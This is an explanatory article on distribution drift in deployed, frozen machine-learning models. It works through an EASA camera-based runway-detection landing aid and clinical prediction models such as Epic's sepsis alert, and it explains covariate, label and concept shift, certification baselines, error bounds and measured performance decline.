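# Distribution drift in deployed machine learning and the frozen, certified model

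## What a trained model assumes and what a certificate covers

Distribution drift is a change, after training, in the probability distribution of the data that a machine-learning model receives. Such a model is a mathematical function with numerical parameters that a computer has fitted to a large collection of examples. The examples come from a particular period, set of places and set of equipment, and conditions keep changing once the model is in service. Hospitals see different patients, cities rebuild their junctions, and technicians replace one camera with another. A model that made few mistakes at release can therefore make more a year later, even though its parameters have not changed.

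An update is the obvious remedy for drift in most software. For aircraft systems and medical devices, however, an authority approves a particular version based on evidence about that version, so developers cannot simply adjust it when conditions change. They usually release a frozen model, whose parameters do not change in operation. Whether such a model can stay fit for use depends on the assumptions made in training and on what its approval covers.

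### A camera that looks for runways

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) works through an example in its concept paper on machine learning (second issue, March 2024) of a landing aid for small private aircraft, drawn from work with the company Daedalean. The system's only external sensor is a camera on the nose that takes pictures of the view ahead. A neural network (a model made of layers of simple connected calculations) finds the runway in the picture. The system then crops the picture around the runway, extracts the runway's geometry, and computes the aircraft's position relative to the runway. Conventional software smooths the result over successive frames. A display shows the pilot how far the aircraft has strayed from the intended glide path, sideways and vertically, much as a radio landing system does. The aid has no connection to the autopilot, so the pilot still makes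 the decisions and flies the aircraft.

The reason to want this is clearest for aircraft with a smaller crew. *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* (2024) starts from a future airliner with one pilot on board, who may not be able to handle every task in the last minutes of a landing.

Companies rarely publish their landing images, so much of the open research relies on a shared dataset called Landing Approach Runway Detection (LARD). *LARD* (Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues, 2023) contains mostly synthetic images, with some hand-labelled footage of real landings. The enlarged version, *LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026), has about 110,000 synthetic images of 260 large airports. It covers only finding the runway in the image, from 6,000 to 280 metres before the runway threshold.

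### Training, validation and inference

The detector is trained by supervised learning, using examples labeled with the right answer. Each example pairs an image *x* with a label *y*. In EASA's example, people make the labels by marking the four corners of the runway in every picture. The network computes an output g(x) from the image, and a cost function measures how far that output is from *y*. A learning algorithm then changes the parameters slightly in a direction that lowers the average cost over the examples, and repeats this many times.

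A low error on the training examples is little proof that a network will do well on new data, since a network with enough parameters can more or less memorise the examples. Engineers therefore use a training set to fit the parameters and a separate validation set to make the choices the algorithm does not, such as how many layers the network has or how large each adjustment should be. Those choices also become tailored to the validation set, so the final score has to come from a test set that was used for neither purpose. In EASA's example, an independent group assembles the test set, and the developers have no access to it while they work.

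How the data is split into training and test sets matters as much as having a split. Successive frames from a single approach are nearly identical, so a random shuffle would put one frame of a given runway in the training set and its neighbour in the test set, and the score would partly measure memory. Bougacha and colleagues avoided this by assigning whole airports to one set or the other, about half to each. One of their detectors, built on the widely used YOLOv8 design, was tested on 53,610 appearances of runways at airports absent from its training data. It reached an average precision of 0.967 on a scale from 0 to 1, a score that rewards finding the runways and penalises false alarms. That figure counts a predicted box as correct when its overlap with the true box is at least half of the area the two cover together. At a threshold of three quarters, the score drops to 0.812. The detector's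 score therefore depends on the threshold even before any drift occurs, and the stricter score is more relevant to a system that later needs precise runway corners.

After testing, engineers adapt the model to the aircraft's own computer and verify it again there, because the conversion can change its behaviour. The installed model then computes outputs for new images, a step called inference, but does not learn from them. EASA calls this arrangement offline learning, as opposed to online learning, in which data from operation keep updating the parameters. *Final Report AFE 87* (2020), published by the aerospace research consortium AVSI and prepared by a group that included Airbus, Boeing, NASA and the US aviation regulator, concluded that the first machine learning in commercial aviation would use offline learning.

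### The same-distribution assumption

A test score is a measurement on past images. It says something about future ones only through an assumption, which a little notation makes visible. Let P be the probability distribution that produced the test examples, images and correct answers together. The model's true error under P is the average loss over everything P could produce:

R_P(g) = E[loss(g(x), y)], with (x, y) drawn from P.

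The test set provides an estimate of this quantity that becomes more precise as the set grows. If a detector misses the runway in 2% of 10,000 independent images, the standard error of that figure is about 0.14 percentage points. In service, however, images come from a distribution Q that may differ from P, and the pilot experiences R_Q. The test score carries over if Q equals P. If Q differs, adding test images from P doesn't help, because they only make the estimate of R_P more precise.

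Suppose, for illustration, that the detector misses 1% of runways in high sun and 10% in low sun, and that 5% of the test images show low sun. The overall miss rate measured in testing is then 1.45%. If a winter timetable raises the share of low-sun approaches to 40%, the overall rate rises to 4.6%, more than three times as high, even though the model and its miss rate in each kind of light haven't changed.

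Weak spots like that are common. The US National Academies' report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) attributes them to the training objective, because an algorithm that minimises overall error will do poorly on rare cases if that improves its results on frequent ones. In its medical example, an imaging system is trained on a university hospital's patients and then installed in a hospital that mostly treats military veterans or people from rural areas, where cases that were rare in training may be routine.

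EASA includes this assumption in its definition of generalisation, which is the ability to perform well on unseen data from the same distribution as the training set. Its entry for "out of distribution" adds that data collected at a different time than the training data are likely to fall outside that distribution. Read literally, this covers nearly every image the detector will process in flight. The entry is probably best read as a warning that later data may differ to a greater or lesser degree, since many differences between last year's images and this year's will not affect the output.

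It is hard to guess which differences affect performance without testing them. In LARD 2.0, Bougacha and colleagues generated images of common approach scenarios with five tools, including virtual globes built on satellite photographs and two flight simulators, and trained a separate detector on images from each. The detector trained only on the simulator X-Plane did well on X-Plane images and poorly on images from every other tool. Detectors trained on two satellite-based sources, ArcGIS and Bing Maps, transferred reasonably well to each other's images, and a detector trained on all five sources had the best average performance. The experiment did not test how performance changes over time, so it can't show how fast a detector would decay in service. It does isolate the assumption, because the task stayed the same and a change in rendering was enough to make a detector perform poorly.

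Engineers can gather some evidence in advance that P resembles Q. In EASA's example, they list the parameters that should matter, such as altitude, distance to the runway, glide slope, time of day and weather, and check that the data cover them. But nobody can collect every combination of inputs, and the National Academies point out that safety then depends on the model behaving smoothly in the gaps between its examples. They also find that some of the assumptions behind a model's validity cannot be checked before deployment. This applies especially to components that are supposed to recognise unfamiliar inputs, since their developers have to guess what will be unfamiliar later.

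### What an authority approves

An authority certifies a system by accepting evidence that it meets its requirements under stated conditions. Medical regulators tend to speak of clearing or authorising a device, but the basic idea is similar. The certificate covers only a specific version of the system, for specific requirements and conditions of use. For EASA's landing aid, those conditions are hard-surface runways, daylight, and weather clear enough to fly by eye.

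The evidence builds up throughout development. In the usual process, as the National Academies describe it, engineers identify the hazards and judge how likely and how severe each one is. They work out safeguards, write them down as safety requirements, design the system to meet them, and verify and validate the result. Maintenance and monitoring follow, and the documentation has to record every later change, including maintenance. In aviation, the disciplined part of this work is called development assurance. AVSI lists ARP4754A, DO-178C and DO-254 as the main standards, and notes that such processes require explicitly specified behaviour that engineers can trace to the actual design, such as the source code.

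A neural network is hard to certify against a written functional specification, as an ordinary component would be, because no line of its code describes, for example, a runway. According to the National Academies, a set of training examples takes the place of that specification. EASA (2026), in a paper for a September conference of Asian and Pacific aviation directors, concludes that nobody can separate a model's behaviour from the data and the learning process behind it.

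The certified baseline is the identified version of a system, with its documents and evidence, that an authority has approved. For the runway detector, a sensible baseline would include the parameters, the software that prepares the images, the camera and processor types, the data sets, the test results and the stated conditions of use. Exactly what a baseline must include is not settled. In its 2024 concept paper, EASA still expected to need guidance on which AI-related data belong to an aircraft's approved design, and on when a change to those data counts as major or minor.

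Configuration control keeps the baseline identifiable. Every item in the baseline has a version, and nobody changes an item without recording the change, assessing its effects and, where the rules require it, obtaining a new approval. Without this control, an investigator could not establish which detector was running on a given aircraft on a given day, or which test results belonged to that detector.

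A safety case explains why the system is safe, which a list of documents alone does not. It is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The National Academies illustrate the method with UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products that requires both evidence and reasoning for every safety claim. For the detector, the top claim might be that its guidance is acceptably safe for daytime approaches in clear weather. One supporting claim would be that it misplaces the runway less often than some agreed limit, with the test score as evidence. This argument depends on the premise that the test images represent the approaches pilots will actually fly. If that premise stops being true, the argument fails even though the test report is still accurate.

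How much evidence an authority wants depends on how much harm a failure could do. Civil aviation grades this with development assurance levels, from A, for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, through B and C to D, where the effects are minor. EASA sorts its machine learning objectives by the same levels. It believes the landing aid could contribute to failures as severe as "hazardous", one step below catastrophic, even though the aid only gives advice. EASA also believes that worse failures would have to be considered if the aid were linked to the autopilot. It wants the effort to reflect both the severity of the risk and how heavily people rely on the output.

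Much of this is still guidance or proposal. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. It then opened a proposed third issue of the concept paper for comment until 12 August (EASA 2026), so details of the 2024 text may change.

### What can change after approval

Suppose an authority has approved the runway detector and the aircraft carrying it enter service. The mix of airports may change first, because owners fly to new places. Bougacha and colleagues began their dataset with the 300 busiest airports in the world, dropped those with poor satellite pictures, and excluded runways without the standard stripes at the threshold. A detector that did well on that dataset would still be untested at a small regional airport with unusual runway markings.

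Seasonal and lighting changes recur every year. LARD 2.0 assumes optimal weather, partly because some of its image sources cannot show night or bad conditions, and it leaves clouds, darkness and seasonal appearance to future work. EASA's example avoids part of the problem by restricting the system to clear daytime conditions, but these still include low winter sun and fresh snow on the ground.

The camera also changes over time. Its lens collects scratches and haze, its sensor can degrade, and a workshop may fit a replacement that renders colours slightly differently. EASA's example guards against one class of data error by using the same source for the training images as for the images in operation, but the two match best when the equipment is new.

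Repainting a runway can change the correct answer, whereas haze on a lens changes only the image. Bougacha and colleagues checked a worldwide database of runway corners and found that the positions were usually a few metres off, and could be further off where maintenance crews had repainted the markings. An error of a few metres at one corner was enough to make a label unusable for them.

The detector's usefulness therefore depends on two conditions, and one can hold without the other. The approaches it is used on must resemble the images it was trained and tested on, or its test results no longer describe its performance. It must also remain the version that the authority examined, or its certificate no longer applies. Leaving the model unchanged as runways, light and lenses change keeps the certificate in force, but the evidence behind it becomes less representative of current conditions.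 Retraining on fresh images may correct this, but it produces a new model that no authority has yet approved.

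## Kinds of drift and how each degrades a fixed model

Changes in light, equipment and paint harm the runway detector in different ways, so they need different remedies. Training on new images of winter approaches might correct the errors caused by low sun, but it would not fix labels that became wrong when a runway was repainted.

Researchers usually sort these changes by starting from the joint distribution p(x, y), the probability that input x arrives together with right answer y. It splits into factors in two ways:

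p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x) = p(y) p(x|y)

The factor p(x) describes how often each input turns up, and p(y|x) gives the probability of each answer for a particular input. Likewise, p(y) describes how common each answer is, and p(x|y) what the inputs look like when that answer is the right one. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, define dataset shift as any difference in the joint distribution between training and use, and name the main kinds after the factor that changes:

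- Covariate shift: p(x) changes and p(y|x) stays the same.
- Label shift, which they call prior probability shift: p(y) changes and p(x|y) stays the same.
- Concept shift: p(y|x) changes while p(x) stays the same, or p(x|y) changes while p(y) stays the same.

The choice of factorisation is partly a claim about causes. Moreno-Torres and colleagues reserve covariate shift for problems where the input causes the answer, and label shift for problems where the answer causes the input, as a disease causes its symptoms. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2020) tests the direction by asking whether the label would have been different if someone had edited the image beforehand. Editing the image would not change a biopsy result, so in that case the disease causes the image. It would change a dermatologist's diagnosis made from the picture, so there the image causes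 the label. The same is true in EASA's example, where people mark the runway corners by eye. A cause can become more or less common without any change in how it produces its effect, so the causal direction suggests which factor is likely to stay the same.

### Covariate shift: more of the inputs a model handles badly

The winter timetable causes a covariate shift because it brings more low-sun approaches without changing where the runway's corners are in any given picture. Castro and colleagues imagine a prostate-cancer model trained mostly on scans of younger men, then used in a clinic where the patients are older and their prostates differ in size and appearance.

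To see the effect on error, divide the inputs into conditions numbered k = 1 to K. Let α_k be the share of condition k in the test data, β_k its share in service, and e_k the model's error rate within it. Then

R_P = Σ α_k e_k and R_Q = Σ β_k e_k, so R_Q − R_P = Σ (β_k − α_k) e_k.

The earlier low-sun example, where the miss rate rose from 1.45% to 4.6%, is this sum with two conditions. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) lists such a change in mixture weights separately, as "sub-population shift". Under this formula, error can fall if easy conditions become more common, but it can never exceed the worst e_k. An engineer who knows the new shares can predict the new error without labelling new images.

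That prediction assumes that each e_k stays constant, but e_k can change when the mix of conditions within a category changes. "Low sun", for example, covers both a sun ten degrees above the horizon and one shining straight into the lens. A condition that never occurred in the test data has no measured e_k. Castro and colleagues make a corresponding point about training, that nothing guarantees performance on kinds of variation missing from the training data.

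Error rates can differ between conditions because the model learned some conditions poorly, which better training could fix, or because the inputs are ambiguous, which training can't fix. A model that gave the best possible answer to every input would remain the best possible under covariate shift, though its error would still rise if ambiguous inputs became common. Moreno-Torres and colleagues confuse this in one example, where they move one class's inputs closer to the other's, assume that p(y|x) has not changed, and show the best boundary between the classes moving. The best answer at each x depends only on p(y|x), so the boundary can't move under that assumption, and the example actually includes some concept shift.

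### Label shift: alarms that mean less

Suppose the landing aid also had to warn of closed runways, which ground crews mark with large crosses. Label shift would occur if a national resurfacing programme made closed runways more common without changing what they look like. It also occurs in medicine when a disease becomes rarer or more common but produces the same signs in those who have it.

Take an alarm with a sensitivity of 90%, meaning that it flags 90% of patients who have the disease, and a specificity of 90%, meaning that it stays silent for 90% of those who don't. Among 1,000 patients at a prevalence of 10%, 100 are ill and the alarm flags 90 of them. It also flags 90 of the 900 healthy patients, so half of the 180 alarms are correct. If prevalence falls to 2%, only 20 patients are ill and the alarm flags 18. It now flags 98 of the 980 healthy patients, so 18 of 116 alarms are correct,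 or about 15.5%. In general, with prevalence π,

share of alarms that are correct = sens × π / [sens × π + (1 − spec) × (1 − π)].

The model's overall error rate is 10% in both cases, because it errs on a tenth of the ill and a tenth of the healthy whatever their proportions. Someone watching only accuracy would notice nothing, while a nurse answering the alarms would find that five in six were false. The threshold for raising an alarm has also become a poor one, at least if errors of both kinds matter equally. At a prevalence of 2%, a device that never raised an alarm would be wrong only 2% of the time. (Nobody would want that device, of course, which is a reason not to judge alarms by accuracy.)

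If sensitivity and specificity have stayed the same, the new prevalence can be calculated from the alarm rate without any diagnoses. When both are 90%, prevalence is (alarm rate − 0.1) / 0.8, so an alarm rate of 11.6% corresponds to the 2% prevalence. Castro and colleagues mention this kind of estimate, and also reweighting the training examples when the new prevalence is known from an epidemiological study. But reweighting requires retraining, and even changing the threshold alters the approved version.

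Label shift also changes p(y|x), as the table of shifts in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) shows. A patient with a slight cough and a faint shadow on the X-ray is less likely to have tuberculosis where tuberculosis is rare. The exception is when the input determines the label by itself. For example, if the crosses that mark a closed runway are unmistakable in every picture, p(y|x) stays the same when closures become more common, and the change fits the definitions of both label shift and covariate shift.

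### Concept shift: a different right answer

If aviation rules began to count a different stripe as the start of the landing area, the correct corners for the same picture would change. In medicine, Castro and colleagues describe health centres that grade scans on slightly different scales, so the same scan gets a different label at another centre. A hospital that adopts a new scale creates the same problem for its existing model.

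A fixed model's error rate can rise a lot when the right answers change, because the model keeps giving the old answers as reliably as before. Suppose a yes-or-no classifier is wrong on a fraction e of inputs, and the right answer then reverses on a fraction q of inputs, chosen independently of where the model errs. Its new error rate is e + q(1 − 2e). If e is 2% and q is 5%, the new error rate is 6.8%, more than three times the original.

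Concept shift can also occur without changing the distribution of the inputs, as *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) points out. A frozen model would then produce the same outputs in the same proportions as before, and only new labels could reveal the problem. Castro and colleagues see no clear remedy unless someone can say how the labelling changed, and they expect that experts may have to relabel at least some of the data.

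### Names that vary between authors

None of this vocabulary is standard. Moreno-Torres and colleagues found authors using "concept drift" for dataset shift in general and "population drift" for covariate shift. They also quote a definition of covariate shift as a change in p(y|x), which most authors hold constant. *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) gives "global drift" as another name for label shift. Castro and colleagues prefer terms suited to radiology, such as "population shift" for covariate shift, "prevalence shift" for label shift and "annotation shift" for concept shift.

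The most misleading use of a drift term may be in the safety literature. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the usual formula for label shift but illustrates it with the arrival of a new class. A classifier with no output for that class will be wrong every time it appears, which is a different failure from the decline in an alarm's predictive value. A paper's formula is a better guide to the kind of drift it describes than the name it uses, and its example is sometimes better than both.

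### Why theory seldom supplies a number

It would be convenient to calculate, from the test score and a pile of unlabelled new inputs, how bad a frozen model could have become. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved the classic inequality of this kind. For a yes-or-no classifier g from a family H of possible classifiers,

R_Q(g) ≤ R_P(g) + ½ d(P, Q) + λ.

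R_P(g) is the source error, the error on the old distribution, which the test set estimates. The divergence d(P, Q) measures how far the inputs have moved in ways that matter to classifiers in H. Any two of these classifiers disagree on some fraction of old inputs and some fraction of new ones, and half of d is the largest gap between those fractions across all pairs. The best joint error, λ, is the smallest value of R_P(h) + R_Q(h) that a single classifier h in H can achieve. If λ is large, no classifier in H does well on both distributions, and training on old data alone is unlikely to produce one that does well on the new distribution.

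To prove the inequality, let h* be the classifier that achieves λ. On new inputs, g can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where g and h* disagree. They disagree at most ½ d more often on new inputs than on old ones. On old inputs, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so they do so at a rate of at most R_P(g) + R_P(h*). Adding these bounds gives the inequality, because the errors of h* on old and new inputs sum to λ.

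Changes in the inputs affect d, which can be estimated without labels, but changes in the right answers affect λ, which can't. If 5% of the answers reverse and the inputs stay the same, d is zero and λ is at least 5%. But anyone with enough labelled new data to estimate λ could measure the model's new error directly. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) finds that bounds of this general form inevitably contain a term nobody can estimate.

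The divergence is troublesome too. For neural networks, nobody can search all pairs of classifiers, and a partial search may miss the worst pair, which would make the bound too low. Estimating d from samples also requires an allowance for chance, which Ben-David and colleagues give as

4 √{[2D ln(2m) + ln(2/δ)] / m},

where m is the number of unlabelled inputs from each distribution, δ is the accepted probability that the bound fails, and D is the VC dimension of H, the largest number of points its classifiers can label in every possible way. With D at 1,000, m at 100,000 and δ at 5%, the allowance is about 1.98. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the bound rules out nothing. Getting the allowance down to 0.1 would take about 60 million inputs from each period, and 1,000 is a small VC dimension by the standards of neural networks.

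Breitholtz and Johansson (2023), in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, tested such bounds in practice. They listed 25 from earlier papers, none of which had computed the whole bound. They then tried four on handwritten digits and chest X-rays, in tasks built to satisfy covariate shift, with every kind of new input also possible in the old data. Even so, all four exceeded 1 in their ordinary form, which made them uninformative. Using part of the training data to set up the calculation made some of them informative. However, that guarantee covers the average of many networks with randomly varied parameters, whereas an authority approves one particular network.

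A newer approach avoids one source of looseness. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, note that the older divergence reaches its maximum whenever some classifier can perfectly tell old inputs from new ones. A faint colour cast from a new lens might be enough, even if it didn't affect the model's ability to find runways. Rosenfeld and Garg instead train a second classifier, the critic, to agree with the deployed model on old inputs and disagree with it as much as possible on new ones. If even the critic can't produce a large gap between disagreement on new inputs and on old ones, they consider a large hidden error unlikely. The resulting error bound held in nearly all their image experiments, including some where accuracy had dropped by 70%. It assumes that the critic's gap is at least as large as the true one,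 and Rosenfeld and Garg state that no bound is possible without assumptions.

That assumption now looks less secure. In *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025) proved that the usual method of training the critic can miss the strongest one even with unlimited data. A weak critic yields a reassuringly low bound that may be false. Their corrected method found a larger gap in almost 80% of the scenarios they tried. Both papers also assume that the true answer for a given input stays the same, so they don't cover concept shift. For a deployed system, the inequalities are probably most useful for showing which assumptions an estimate of new error requires.

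### Failures that are not drift

Drift is a change in the distribution of inputs, so a single strange image is not drift. A hot-air balloon in front of the runway may confuse the detector, but if balloons are as rare as before, the distribution is the same. Hodge and colleagues describe two kinds of strange input to a traffic-sign detector built for Europe. A Chinese sign is outside the stated conditions of use, while a rare European sign is within them but may still count as strange because the training images hardly include it. Drift can also happen without any strange inputs. The winter timetable can increase the share of low-sun images even if every one of them resembles an image in the training set.

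Sensor failure is harder to separate from covariate shift. Hodge and colleagues list a camera that produces blurred images, and software that mistakes Fahrenheit for Celsius, among the causes of covariate shift. Statistically they are right, since the model receives different inputs. But repairing the camera can restore the old distribution, which is not possible when the patient population has changed.

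An adversarial input is an image designed to make the model fail. The weighted sum above doesn't apply to such inputs, because the attacker picks the worst case instead of drawing conditions at random. One adversarial image barely changes the distribution, but if attackers persist, as spammers do, their inputs become part of what the model ordinarily receives. Moreno-Torres and colleagues include adversarial settings among those where dataset shift commonly occurs.

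A fault present from the start would have caused the same errors on the day of release. It may be a bug or a sign that the network never learned. It may also come from how people gathered the data. Castro and colleagues point out that doctors biopsy only suspicious skin lesions, so biopsied lesions are not a representative training sample. This is not drift, because nothing has changed since training, though much of the literature would call it dataset shift. Drift and existing faults often act together. For example, the detector was always weak in low sun, and the winter timetable made that weakness more harmful.

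### Sudden, gradual and seasonal drift

*Correcting for case-mix shift when developing clinical prediction models* distinguishes abrupt, gradual, incremental and recurring changes, and uses the COVID-19 pandemic to show how quickly patients and care can change. *Automated Interpretation of Lung Sounds by Deep Learning in Children With Asthma* reports that hospitals had to switch off a widely used sepsis alert during the pandemic because it could not adapt to the new mix of patients. That review uses "drift" only for gradual change, a distinction many other authors ignore.

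Replacing the runway detector's camera causes sudden drift, while haze building up on the lens causes gradual drift. Sudden drift starts on a specific date, which helps an investigator find the cause. Gradual drift may make no visible difference from one week to the next.

Whether seasonal change counts as drift depends on the periods being compared. Suppose a detector misses 5% of runways during the three winter months and 1% during the rest of the year. A test set that samples the whole year evenly gives a miss rate of 2%, and there is no drift from one year to the next. A pilot who flies only in winter still experiences a 5% miss rate. Retraining each spring on the past few months would make little sense, because those months don't represent the coming summer.

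### When using the model changes the data

Some drift comes from the model's own use. Researchers call this performative prediction, and *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) describes the standard version, in which deploying a model may change both the inputs and the outcomes that follow from them. Freezing the parameters does not prevent this drift, because people respond to a frozen model's outputs as readily as to any other model's.

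The landing aid would probably have a mild effect of this kind. If it works, pilots stay closer to the glide path and pictures taken from far off the path become rarer, so the detector's error might well fall. But a successor trained on those flights would have fewer examples of the bad approaches in which pilots most need help. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes a more extreme form, in which decisions based on a model shrink one group's share of the training data each round until it reaches zero.

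*Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) distinguishes self-fulfilling loops, in which a prediction makes similar inputs more common, from self-defeating ones, in which it makes them rarer. In medicine, "self-fulfilling" more often refers to the outcome. If a model predicts that certain patients will do badly and doctors therefore withhold treatment, those patients may do badly, and the model will look accurate in the records. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) studies such cases, in which a model does harm even though its performance holds up after release. It also notes that worse measured performance may be a sign of benefit.

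### Three hard cases

A single event can cause more than one kind of drift. *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* conjectures that the sources of shift occur together more often than not, and gives the example of new patient eligibility rules, which may change p(x), p(y) and p(y|x) at once.

If a new standard for runway markings changes only the pattern of the stripes, the corners stay where they were and the detector faces covariate shift, possibly toward pictures unlike any in its training set. If the standard also moves the point where the landing area begins, the correct answers for some pictures change, so there is concept shift as well. Airports would repaint over several years, and during that time the same picture could have different correct answers at different airports. Engineers would need new images in the first case and new labelling rules in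 the second.

A replaced camera looks like plain covariate shift, because the scene is the same but the pixels differ. Castro and colleagues classify the hospital equivalent, a change of scanner, separately as acquisition shift. Their example is a model trained on scans from a powerful research machine and then used on scans from ordinary clinical ones. They separate it because the link between the physical scene and the image has changed, which can also change the right answer. Suppose a workshop mounts the new camera pointing one degree lower. The runway's corners in any given picture are still where they appear to be, so the detector's right answer is unchanged and the event is only covariate shift for that component. But the same picture now corresponds to a different aircraft position, which makes the event concept shift for the system as a whole. The software that computes the glide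 path from the corners will be wrong unless someone recalibrates it.

The hardest case is when clinicians treat patients earlier because of an alert. If the earlier alarm, with 90% sensitivity and specificity, monitors 1,000 patients, 100 of whom are on course to deteriorate, it flags 90 of those 100 and 90 others. If early treatment then prevents deterioration in half of the 90 correctly flagged patients, the records will show 55 deteriorations, 45 of them flagged. The alarm's apparent sensitivity drops to 82% and the share of alarms that seem correct halves to 25%, even though the model is no worse and 45 patients are better off.

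The fall in recorded deteriorations, from 10% to 5.5%, resembles label shift but is concept shift by the formulas. The outcome that follows from a given set of signs has changed, while patients look the same as before at the moment of the alert, so the number of alarms has stayed at 180. Under label shift, it would have dropped to 144.

Whether the model is now wrong depends on what it was supposed to predict. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) takes a risk score to mean the risk under typical care if no model had informed that care. By that definition the alarm is as good as it was before, but nobody can observe how a patient helped by the alarm would have fared without it. Retraining on the new records would make the model worse. It would learn that patients with these signs often recover and would rate them as lower risk, even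 though they recover because an alarm went off. The paper concludes that a safe update needs recent data from care without the model, which means withholding the score from some patients' doctors.

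## How much deployed models have degraded

Showing that a model has degraded requires measuring the same fixed model at the same place and in the same way on two dates, and finding it worse on the second. If a model does worse at another hospital than at the developer's, it has failed to transfer, and that problem would have existed on the first day of use. A single bad result may only mean that the model was weak from the start. These three findings are easy to confuse, and a well-known case in medicine contains more than one of them.

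### The Epic sepsis alert

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and doctors try to treat it early. In 2018, Epic Systems, which makes hospital record software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The first version had static coefficients, as *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* notes, so it was a frozen model.

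*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan in 2018 and 2019. The main measure was the AUROC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops the condition than to one who doesn't. It is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect model. The Epic model's AUROC was 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's internal documentation, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. At the hospital's alert threshold, the model raised alerts in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis.

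The study had no earlier Michigan result to compare with, so that gap is not evidence of drift. Part of the gap comes from how sepsis was defined. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but identified sepsis from billing codes alone, which he considered imprecise. If he is right, the model was weak from the start at the task hospitals wanted it for. Performance also depended on the hospital. Outside tests of the first version gave AUROCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

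In April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 inpatient, the University of Michigan switched off its sepsis alert because nurses reported too many alarms. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, attribute this to a change in the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. One of them chaired the committee that made the decision, but their letter gives no accuracy figures.

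Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted the alerts before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case. The share of inpatients who set off an alert on a given day rose from 9% three weeks before that case to 21% three weeks after it. Hospitals had meanwhile cancelled elective operations and had 35% fewer patients, so the remaining ones were sicker on average. If the only change had been that patients without alerts went home, the daily count would have stayed at 953, or 14% of the remaining 6,634 patients. It rose to 1,363, so there were also more patients with high scores.

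This shows that the model's inputs changed over time, but the study didn't measure whether the alerts became less accurate. The Michigan alert had performed poorly before the pandemic, so drift can't explain all of its problems.

Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can tune on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across sites, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version, running silently on the same patients. The alert threshold the new version needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases still varied between sites, from 14 to 37 on a scale of 100, and only 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged at those thresholds had sepsis.

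All four health systems had tuned the model, so the results don't show how much of the improvement came from tuning and how much from the new design. The data show variation between sites, but because they begin right after installation, they give little evidence of how the second version's performance will change over time. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version.

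### Fixed models followed for several years

The US Veterans Health Administration uses a risk score to find patients who are likely to die or be hospitalized within 90 days. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) recalculated the score for more than five million veterans each December from 2016 to 2020, keeping the original coefficients from 2016 data. They found no significant change in any measure between 2016 and 2018. By 2020, however, the share of high-risk patients who died or were hospitalized had fallen from 18.3% to 14.3%, which meant about 18,000 more false positives.

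Nearly all of this drop follows from the outcome becoming rarer. The share of veterans who died or were hospitalized fell from 3.76% to 2.97%, while the model's sensitivity barely changed, from 48.4% to 47.8%. The analysis always counts the top tenth of scores as high risk, so the share of flagged patients with the outcome is roughly sensitivity × prevalence / 0.10. If sensitivity had stayed at 48.4%, the lower prevalence alone would have reduced that share to 14.4%. Overall accuracy was 89.87% in both years, as can happen under label shift.

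Kolla and colleagues associate the decline mainly with the pandemic, but the timing only partly fits. About two thirds of the decline had already appeared in the December 2019 scores, whose 90-day outcomes ran to March 2020, when the pandemic was just starting to disrupt US hospitals. When the researchers refitted the model on 2016 data without the inputs that had shifted or that had the strongest effects, the drift was as large as before, as would be expected if the main change was in how often veterans were admitted.

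A risk score can also keep ranking patients well while its probabilities become wrong. In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict hospital admission from information recorded at triage, using 133,814 emergency visits to a hospital in Perth, Australia, in 2016 and 2017. They froze the model and tested it on every quarter from 2018 to 2023. No one at the hospital acted on the predictions, so the deployment was simulated, but the study does isolate drift at one site.

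The frozen model's AUROC averaged 0.875, slightly better than the 0.860 of the training period, and never fell below 0.844. Its bed forecasts, made by adding up the predicted probabilities of admission, were much less reliable. Their average daily error grew from almost nothing in the training period to 7.4 beds. Some of this growth is misleading, because a model's average prediction tends to match the data used to fit it. Still, the error was worst in early 2022, during Western Australia's first major COVID-19 wave.

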